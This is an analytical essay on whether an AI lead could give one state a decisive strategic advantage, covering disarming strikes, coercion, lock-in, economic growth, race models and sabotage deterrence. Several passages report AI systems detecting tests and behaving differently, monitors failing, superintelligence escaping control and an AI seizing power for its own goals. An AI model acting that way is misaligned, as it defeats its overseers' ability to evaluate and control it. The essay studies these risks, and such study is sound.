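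After finding a project, the dominant state could threaten its owners, hack the computers or bomb the building. AI might supply better cyber weapons and drones for these attacks. But Delaney notes that AI development might survive them if it were housed in hardened underground data centres or spread over many sites. The dominant state would also have to deal with the other eight nuclear-armed states, including its friends. An American president who was ready to destroy a data centre in Russia might hesitate to destroy one in France.

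Governing the defeated would take far more people than watching their laboratories. If an occupier needed 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, China alone would require 28 million. Robots could replace many of them, and AI could read every message and track everyone by their face. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But existing surveillance states rely on local police and officials who know the language and the neighbourhood. It is unclear how well AI could replace them in a hostile foreign country. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology and still failed to keep its chosen government in power in Afghanistan.

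The dominant state could avoid most of this work and still satisfy Pimpale's test by letting the defeated govern themselves and punishing only forbidden research. But self-government would also make it easier for them to organise against the dominant state, and they would have an obvious grievance.

Political change at home could end a country's dominance even without foreign resistance. An American policy of suppressing all rivals would have to survive 25 presidential elections in a century. If each election had a 5% chance of producing a president who abandoned the policy, it would have a 28% chance of lasting the century. Obedient AI could reduce this risk by doing the work of officials and soldiers who might refuse orders, but a president who no longer needed their cooperation might also be able to stay in power without elections. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points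 out that a state that wins the AI race may be unable to keep its own politics stable.

Finally, the state has to control the AI that does all this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that superintelligence could take the world from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. But if the superintelligence escaped human control, it might end up at the top of that hierarchy. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Developers could use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but the monitor might have the same faults as the system it monitors. Current models can often detect when developers are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so good behaviour in tests is limited evidence of how a system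 would behave with real power.

An AI that stayed obedient for six months might be enough for a state that only wanted to win one war, but a state that wanted to dominate the world permanently would also have to keep its AI under control permanently. Rendall and colleagues warn that early success could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

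### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States met few of these conditions when it was the only state with nuclear weapons, from July 1945 to August 1949. In 1946 its stockpile contained fewer than a dozen of the cores that make a bomb explode, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, but by mid-1947 the country had 13 and too few trained teams to assemble them.

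A ruthless government could still have started bombing Soviet cities and continued as fast as its factories delivered new weapons. American planners did not expect this to be enough. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of war plans that treated atomic bombing as a more powerful version of the bombing of Germany and Japan. The first plan, Pincher, combined atomic attacks on Soviet industry with a naval blockade while the United States mobilised to invade. The planners hoped the bombing would make the invasion unnecessary.

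In 1949 a military study called the Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not appreciably weaken the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. The Soviet Union had already lost a huge territory and much of its army to Germany in 1941 and gone on to win. Its army could also have overrun much of Western Europe while the bombing continued. The Harmon Report still considered the bomb useful, as the only way to inflict serious damage quickly, even though it could not win the war alone.

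Striking first had support inside the government. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. It wanted the United States to rethink what counts as aggression, so that American forces could act before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, marked these passages for Truman's attention and left the decision to him.

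Military officers also made the case in print. A 1947 article in *Air Quarterly Review* argued that the best defence was to attack first and in force. A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote that an informed public would give the country's leaders the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. Two senior figures publicly called for preventive war after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

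Preventive war never became policy. According to Gentile, this was partly because Americans believed their country should not strike first and nobody could say which Soviet action would justify an attack. Military studies also predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years, so waiting did not seem disastrous. Truman later wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile believes Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, but his decisions fit the remark. Pimpale notes that the Soviet Union could not reliably deliver bombs to America until the mid-1950s, so preventive war remained tempting after the American nuclear monopoly ended. President Eisenhower rejected such a war because of the deaths it would cause, saying there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

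The United States also tried to make its atomic monopoly permanent by agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed atomic energy under an international authority. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that America's friends could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The Soviet government chose to build its own bomb, with help from spies inside the American programme. Its first test, in August 1949, surprised the US government, which had failed to follow the progress of its most important rival project.

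By Pimpale's test, the United States clearly lacked the will, and probably the ability, to stop the Soviet programme. It would have had to find the laboratories in a huge closed country before satellites existed, destroy them with scarce bombs, and then keep Soviet physicists from starting again. The American atomic monopoly is therefore good evidence that being the only owner of a revolutionary weapon is not enough for permanent dominance. It is weaker evidence about an AI leader with better surveillance. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI could also help to design the next weapon and build the factories for it. But the American lead in AI in late 2026 is six to nine months, much shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly.

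An AI acting for itself might also be less cautious than Truman. Dialogue Review reports Bostrom's view that many of the constraints that stop people from using a decisive strategic advantage would not stop an artificial system. Few people would bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it, because losing it all would hurt more than doubling it would help. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would take the bet if the chance of winning were 51%.

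### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, if its economy became large enough. Suppose a country produces 25% of world output and AI lets it grow by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. To produce 90% of world output, the country needs a ratio of 9, which is 27 times the starting value:

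years needed = ln(27) / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 14

If the others start growing just as fast before then, the ratio stops rising and the country's share stays where it is.

| Time until the others match its growth | Share of world output at which it stops |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 28% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 77% |
| 14 years | 90% |

A lead of a few months or years therefore makes the leading country richer but leaves it far from dominance. The result depends much more on how long other countries take to catch up than on how large the leading country was at the start.

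Forethought examines a version in which the others copy the growth pattern and still fall behind. After AGI, an economy could turn its output into more robots and chips, which do more work and produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Forethought models this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose two economies that don't trade start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.005. The first initially grows at a rate of 30% a year and the second at 20%. After two years they have reached 150 and 67, and after three years 600 and 100. The larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output a few months later, so at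 best it describes the period before an economy meets physical limits.

Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and it calls its own conclusions tentative. It also discusses several objections that apply even if growth does speed up.

Trade could keep one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. If the United States had 25% of world output and the other countries traded freely with each other, they would act like a single economy three times as large and would grow faster. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull ahead alone. Forethought thinks the United States could pass that threshold, because Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies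 together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, so a break in trade would be very expensive at first. Forethought replies that even if a break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total and could recover quickly if growth was fast enough. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

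Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously. Rivals can copy what the leader has to invent. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time, which already made similar systems easier to reproduce. Rivals can also copy physical products, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A superintelligent system made in America might teach workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there.

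The American government could forbid such sales, but it would have to act against its own companies and make its citizens poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks this would need an unusual degree of coordination. A small group that had seized power might manage it. An alliance that wanted to stay ahead of authoritarian states might too, and existing export controls on AI chips are a mild version of this.

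An alliance of this kind could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought answers that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the alliance together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

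A country could lose even a very large share of world output, since it would eventually run out of things to invent and others could catch up. Forethought suggests that resources in space could make the lead last. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep an advantage that others could not copy. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources, particularly if other countries anticipated the attempt.

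Forethought considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company that started with $1 trillion of machines and factories and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If doubling took a year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought at first thought a one-year doubling time was more realistic soon after AGI, but now thinks faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved its own software.

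All of this leaves out armed resistance, as Forethought says. A country with 90% of world output could afford enormous numbers of satellites, interceptors and drones, but until it built and used them, growth alone would not stop its rivals from using their nuclear weapons and laboratories. Those rivals would also have years to see their share of output shrinking.

### Does a gradual takeoff rule out a decisive advantage?

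The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is often called the *takeoff*. Early writers such as Bostrom considered takeoffs of hours or days, after which the first project would be far ahead of everyone else. Pimpale expects a takeoff with current methods to take months or years. Several projects could then take off at the same time, which would make a decisive strategic advantage less likely.

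Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage. He built on a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that the strongest country could several times since that revolution began have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. If it became 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would be enough.

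Technology companies often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could keep its lead by hiding its discoveries while using everyone else's published ones. Spying and leaks would not become 10 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

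One objection to the historical comparison is that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, its tanks might soon have run out of fuel and spare parts, because the surrounding economy could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered Western Europe first and used the industry there. Both are guesses, but the objection also applies to fielding new weapons, because a design 30 years ahead of its time needs materials and factories that may not exist yet.

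Christiano objected that a project that hides its discoveries cannot sell them. In a fast-growing economy, competitors who sell theirs would earn more, buy more computers and overtake it. But he accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo pointed out that a government could also avoid the funding problem by taxing the growing economy. The argument that a project could gain a decisive advantage is therefore stronger for the United States or China than for a company.

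Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world publishes 10 important ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, the leader is three years ahead. If AI raises the world's output to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead. A lead in time therefore shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large share of that progress.

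The lead in ideas may matter more in a war than the lead in years, because weapons depend on what engineers know, not on when they learned it. The original argument still fails by that measure. In the example, 30 years of progress at the old pace amounts to 300 ideas, and the leader is only 30 ahead. It would have to discover far more in secret than it does now. Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in its original form but still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible, for instance if a single company did 30% of the important research when takeoff began.

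### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Until now, no ruler has held power for longer than a human lifetime, and successors often want something different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove this limit. They think it would be technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is called *lock-in*. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by Riedel in which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time.

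Their argument begins with the fact that computers can copy information exactly. Suppose a regime stores its goals in three places, and each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted before the next check. If each check restores the version held by most copies, the chance that the digit ends up wrong falls to about 3 in a million. With nine copies, it falls to about 1 in 8 trillion. An AI built around those goals would not grow old or retire, and its engineers could replace any copy whose goals had changed.

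AI workers could then replace the soldiers, police and officials on whom every past regime has depended. A dictator loses power if the army refuses to shoot, but an army of loyal AI systems would not refuse. If the regime already dominated the world, no foreign power could overthrow it either.

However, copying a regime's goals exactly does not prevent them from failing in new conditions. A rule that "citizens must obey the president" does not specify whether a digital copy of the president counts as the president. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a regime could preserve minds as well as rules, and consult an unchanged copy of its founder or an AI adviser about each new question. But that copy's knowledge would become increasingly outdated, and if it learned, it might change its mind.

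Copying also preserves mistakes, so if the regime's engineers gave the AI slightly wrong goals, nine perfect copies would all share them. The argument therefore holds only if somebody has already worked out how to control superintelligence. If nobody has, an AI might lock in its own goals instead of the regime's.

To last very long, a regime would also need an extremely low risk of collapse each year. A regime with a 1% yearly risk has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 9,500. For the same chance of lasting a million years, it would have to be below about 1 in 9.5 million. The risk might fall over time as the regime removed its weaknesses, but there is no data from human institutions that would let anyone estimate such small risks.

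Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays argued that AI could produce societies that are stable for billions of years, but he considers this one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues make a more careful argument about what would be technically possible, but it does not show that any government would want to fix its goals forever, or that it could first defeat everyone who objected. Lock-in might explain how a state's dominance lasts, but the state would generally need to dominate the world before it could lock in its values worldwide.

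If AI police prevented a revolution for 80 years, the regime would outlast most of the people living under it, and it would matter to them even if it didn't last millions of years. This more modest kind of permanence is much more plausible, and it doesn't require perfect copies or a solution to the problem of changing conditions.

The same methods could preserve restraint. Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create an AI that lacks this restriction. If this worked, later presidents could not use those systems to conquer China. Delaney doubts that a government would agree to limit itself this much.

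## How arguments move from one outcome to another

Each of the four outcomes would require an AI lead to achieve something different and sustain it for a different length of time.

| Outcome | Capabilities it needs | Who must be unable to respond | How long the advantage must last | Strongest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional victory | Finding targets, striking at scale, replacing losses | The enemy forces fighting over the aim of the war | Until the aim is secure, from weeks to years | The loser can turn the war into a nuclear standoff |
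| Disarming strike | Finding and destroying every kind of launcher, delaying launch orders, intercepting what survives | Almost every crew and commander in the rival's nuclear forces | Two to five years of preparation, then about an hour | Nobody can test the whole strike, and one submarine may be enough to retaliate |
| Coercion | A visible threat, a bearable demand, a believable assurance | Nobody, since the target has to choose to comply | Until the target complies, or longer if it could take the concession back | The target doubts that complying will keep it safe |
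| Permanent dominance | Stopping every rival project, governing or deterring the defeated, controlling one's own AI | Every government and group in the world | Indefinitely | A single undetected project can end it |

An argument for one outcome in the table is not by itself an argument for another. Several well-known authors move from one outcome to another without giving a new argument, though not all of them move between the same two outcomes.

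### From the Gulf War to locked-in rule

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, touches on all four outcomes in a few pages. *Against racing to AGI* quotes it as the core of the case for racing and says his forecast has reportedly been influential in American policy circles. The table shows which of his steps he supports with a separate argument.

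| Step | Outcome | Does it have its own argument? | What it takes from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's lead in 1991 | Conventional victory | Yes: automated research, with the Gulf War as an example | Nothing |
| The leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces | Disarming strike | Yes, but a short one: sensors, tiny drones and interceptors | Very fast research and production |
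| The leader would have "complete dominance" | Not specified | No | The disarming strike |
| A lead of months could let the leader threaten every opposing official with death | Coercion | Only a list of possible weapons | A rival that cannot answer them |
| A dictator could lock in his rule | Permanent dominance | Yes, for rule at home | For rule abroad, complete dominance |

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army could go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to stealth aircraft a few years later. The Gulf War is weak evidence of what such a lead would do against a competent opponent, but it at least concerns the relevant outcome.

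The Gulf War doesn't show that a military lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner therefore gives new reasons, predicting that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would cross the border and sabotage the rival's weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. But he covers this in one paragraph, without discussing launch on warning, decoys or the lack of a full test. His only real-world example is an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%", but the remaining 1% could have destroyed three cities if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads.

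Aschenbrenner's wording becomes firmer as his argument proceeds. The lead "could" bring a victory like the one in the 1991 Gulf War, it "seems likely" to defeat nuclear deterrents, and a couple of years' lead "would" mean complete dominance. But if dominance depends on a disarming strike, it can't be more likely than a successful strike. Aschenbrenner accepts that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, and replies that the leader would not need godlike inventions. That is a reasonable answer for a conventional war, which a few good new weapons might win, but it is less convincing for a disarming strike, which has to work almost perfectly.

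Aschenbrenner's essay covers coercion only through examples. He imagines small drone swarms that threaten opposing leaders and their families, and an engineered disease for which the leading side withholds the cure. He does not ask why officials who gave in would expect to be spared.

The argument about locked-in rule is separate and more developed. Like Finnveden and colleagues, Aschenbrenner expects obedient AI to remove the threat of a coup or revolt. This explains how a government might keep power over its own people, but not how it would come to rule other countries. For example, a Chinese leadership that could never be overthrown at home would still face a threat from American submarines.

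### "Superweapons" and "wonder weapons"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that an AI "superweapon" might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance and could gain complete control over its rivals.

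This distinction avoids much of the confusion in Aschenbrenner's essay. But the second level still combines a disarming strike with complete control, although a state that had disarmed China would then have to govern it or keep it from rebuilding. The list of possible superweapons also includes "fog of war machines", which could strengthen deterrence because a state could use them to hide its own missile trucks.

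Hendrycks and colleagues then compare a nation that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison conveys how large the gap might be, but the Aztecs had no way to destroy cities in Spain. Even the Spaniards did not win through technology alone, since they had tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

The comparison also serves different purposes. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, while Hendrycks and colleagues use the possibility of a monopoly to argue that nobody should try for one. Their argument may only require that a rival government fears a monopoly, even if the weapons would not work.

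Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND made a more limited claim in a February 2025 paper, though their wording suggests a larger one. Mitre (2025) presented the paper's argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The first of the five problems is that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at finding flaws in computer defences that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike".

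The phrase echoes the "splendid first strike" of nuclear strategy, but Mitre's version would prevent only retaliation by cyberattack, and the enemy would still have its missiles. He expects such a weapon to upset the military balance in "key theaters", meaning particular regions, so his claim mainly concerns conventional war.

Other authors can easily drop that limit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, which describes the belief in AI dominance without endorsing it, draws on Mitre and Predd and on Aschenbrenner for a list of weapons that AI might produce. One is cyberwarfare that could completely disable "retaliatory capabilities". That wording no longer restricts the effect to cyber retaliation, so a reader could take it to include nuclear missiles. In the doctrine's next step, the leading power can neutralise any adversary cheaply and then maintain an unassailable world order.

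Mitre also gives a reason to doubt that being first would decide much. The history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. The general shift in the balance of power that he describes as his second problem would therefore favour the country with better factories and training, even if its rival had invented AGI.

### A race in which the loser gets nothing

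David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, puts complete domination into a mathematical model of the race. Two states compete to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of an AGI that its developer can control, π the probability of controlling it, S the loser's share of the value, and I the winner's development costs. If nobody can control the AGI, each state suffers damage D. The average payoffs are

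winner: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

loser: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The damage from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares winning with losing. Winning is better whenever

(1 − 2S) × π × V > I

Suppose I is 10, D is 1,000, π is 50% and the loser gets nothing. Each state then prefers to deploy first if V is above 20. But because of the risk of catastrophe, deploying is worth more than having no AGI only if V is above 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A state in this range deploys an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off, because it assumes that its rival will otherwise deploy one.

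Tan sets S close to zero because AGI would, he argues, speed up progress in every field, and cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That supports a large advantage, but not the claim that the loser could not retaliate. Even if the loser kept 40% of the value, each state in the model would still want to deploy first whenever V was above 100, so the race doesn't depend on the loser getting nothing.

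The omission of retaliation matters more. If the loser's nuclear forces survive and it resists the winner's demands, the winner alone might suffer an extra average loss of, say, 300. Because this loss falls only on the winner, it does not cancel out, and V must exceed 620 for winning to be better than losing. Tan finds a similar effect for liability rules that punish only the state or company that deploys unsafe AGI. His conclusion that the prospect of disaster cannot restrain the race therefore holds only if the disaster affects both sides equally, and a nuclear response to the winner's demands might not.

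### Why the meaning shifts

Part of the confusion arises because writers use one term for several outcomes. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as one sufficient for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale applies the term to disarming all other nuclear states simultaneously. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* lists three ways to gain such an advantage: outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing wonder weapons, or undermining an enemy's ability to retaliate. Evidence for any one of these can then look like evidence for world domination.

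Historical examples cause a similar problem. Iraq in 1991 and the Aztecs both lost badly, but neither had nuclear weapons. One way to test a historical comparison is to ask what the losing side could still have destroyed when it lost. If it could have destroyed very little, the example supports a claim about winning battles but not about defeating a nuclear power.

Some arguments also treat having a capability as the same as using it. The American nuclear monopoly did not lead to an attack on the Soviet Union, and Aschenbrenner does not propose attacking China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in Chinese affairs. The United States would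 be getting its way by coercion, so the plan depends on China believing an American promise, and weapons cannot create that belief.

These accounts often leave out how opponents would adapt. Aschenbrenner writes that AI could find the quietest "current" submarines, but China could change its submarines or how it uses them. Yet he expects China to make an extraordinary effort in AI itself. It could build more power plants than the United States, steal American algorithms and perhaps steal a finished model. If he is right about that, the American lead may be too short to build the weapons he describes.

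Finally, some arguments invoke decisive weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Aschenbrenner refers to completely new paradigms that nobody can yet imagine, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "unknown unknowns". Weisiger observes that almost by definition nobody can say exactly what a wonder weapon would look like. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls arguments of this kind "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play.

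Fearon illustrates this with an imaginary debate in which one side answers each countermeasure by crediting AGI with a new power. For example, if one side says a state could smuggle its bombs past a perfect missile defence, the other replies that perhaps AGI could detect all smuggling. Fearon adds that anyone who believes AGI would bring such unlimited powers has no good reason to race for them, because no institution could make it safe to trust even one's own government with them. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere.

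Unknown weapons still matter. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and sketched the nuclear chain reaction. Strategists in 1932 could not have described the atomic bomb, but they would have been wrong to assume that no such weapon was possible. The possibility of unknown inventions is a good reason to be less confident about the future of deterrence. But we can't infer from it which of the four outcomes will follow, and some of these inventions may help the defender.

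### How one lead could bring all four outcomes

The best defence of these arguments is that a large enough lead might make the distinctions between outcomes unimportant. Suppose the United States is six years ahead and China cannot close the gap any faster. By the fourth year, the Americans have built enough sensors, drones and interceptors to destroy China's nuclear forces. Every morning for a month, they show Beijing the position of every Chinese submarine, and the submarines cannot escape whatever is tracking them. The United States then demands inspectors in every Chinese data centre.

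Chinese leaders might well agree. If they refused, the United States could disarm China and would then be much freer to use its conventional forces. Once in place, the inspectors could stop China from building a rival AI, which is a large part of what permanent dominance requires. The ability to carry out a disarming strike would alone make the other three outcomes much easier to achieve. Even Chinese doubts about American promises would matter less, because the United States could take by force much of what China would not concede.

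For this to work, the lead has to last longer than the leader needs to build the disarming force and use it to stop its rivals. Pimpale estimates that preparing the strike would take two to five years. If getting inspectors into place takes another year, the lead must last about three to six years. The American lead in late 2026 is six to nine months, so it would have to be 4 to 12 times as long. A shorter lead would be enough if the leader built faster, but all the sensors, drones, interceptors and inspections would then have to be ready within months.

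The lead on the day AGI arrives therefore matters less than how it changes afterwards. A nine-month lead could grow to several years if AI improved itself quickly or the leader sabotaged its rivals. Delaney similarly argues that there is no single threshold at which superintelligence suddenly gives one country supremacy. If Chinese AI always remains nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its power just because the United States reached some level a week earlier.

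Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years would be enough, or even months if AI improves itself very fast. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly superintelligence could build things and make them work reliably. Three years would still be optimistic if China responded with cheap countermeasures that did not need advanced AI. The calculation also leaves out Russia and the other nuclear states, which might not accept American inspectors even if China did.

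### Gradual and abrupt gains

The outcome a government expects affects whether it will try to stop a rival's AI programme. Pruet and colleagues argue that the trailing state has a much stronger reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive abruptly than if they grow gradually.

Suppose China would lose 30 units of value by attacking American AI, mostly from the risk of war. If an American lead would only make American drones and missiles somewhat better, China would lose 10 by waiting, so it waits. If the lead would allow a disarming strike, China would lose 80 by waiting, so it attacks. If Chinese leaders are unsure which to expect, attacking is the better choice when they put the chance of a disarming strike above about 29%. An American official who calls every large AI advantage "decisive" could raise that estimate without any change in American weapons.

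Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas and ordinary ones elsewhere. They give recent AI progress in cybersecurity as an example. Such an AI might give its owner a sudden advantage in disabling an enemy's computers but no help in finding submarines. Conventional war could then change abruptly for the enemy while its nuclear deterrent stayed as strong as before. But if the enemy's leaders could not tell which abilities the AI had, they might respond as if the deterrent were in danger too.

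### Racing

The case for racing is strongest if the winner could disarm or permanently dominate the loser. *Against racing to AGI* presents the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

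Now suppose nuclear deterrence survives, so that a state that stays out while its rival races keeps most of what it has and gets 2.5 instead of 0. That is better than the 2 it would get by racing too, though it might still be tempted to race alone for the 4. The numbers are only illustrative, but changing this payoff shows how much of the case for racing depends on the belief that the loser loses everything. In their paper, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that without a decisive advantage the race has no clear finishing line, just as there is no "GDP race".

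Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, the losing state has a strong reason to start a war before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman also expect racing to increase the risk of losing control of the AI and to undermine liberal democracy. Their argument is much weaker against a race for better conventional weapons, because those weapons would not threaten a nuclear-armed rival's survival.

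Aschenbrenner knows that a close race would be dangerous, so he wants the United States to have a "healthy lead" and use some of it for safety, for example by delaying its most advanced AI by six months. After that delay, the country would still be 18 months ahead if it had started with a two-year lead, but only zero to three months ahead if it had started with its current lead. If he is also right that months could be decisive, an American president would find it very hard to approve the delay.

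A government mainly worried about conventional war has less reason to hurry to AGI, because it would gain more from factories, trained crews and missiles that an enemy cannot easily find. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than any other's, and that this depends more on politics and organisation than on the AI. Mitre recommends looking for possible wonder weapons, but he also wants military staff to experiment with AI and the government to plan for surprises such as China getting ahead.

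### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring any attempt at a strategic monopoly by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' computers, cooling or power supply, and then bomb the centres. Its last resort would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

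They think this situation already exists because AI projects are easy to damage. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, which would give rivals several more years to sabotage it. Satellites would be able to see an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence in a desert compound, and they do not expect China to wait for it to succeed. To keep sabotage from growing into a war, they want states to agree in advance what each kind of attack means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots for consumers.

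MAIM assumes that China's nuclear weapons are strong enough today to make the United States hesitate to retaliate for sabotage, but that China expects those weapons to stop protecting it once America has superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expect their deterrent to survive, they have much less reason to risk sabotage. The threat therefore makes sense if China expects a disarming strike or permanent dominance, but hardly makes sense if it expects only a conventional advantage.

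Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with a probability for each if the earlier ones are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still probably fail.

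Each claim faces serious objections. China may doubt that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, or may not notice a sudden breakthrough in time. It may also expect to copy American AI quickly enough that no large lead develops. Even if China is frightened, AI development has no obvious red line like the launch of a missile, so the United States could add a few more chips every month without giving China a clear reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

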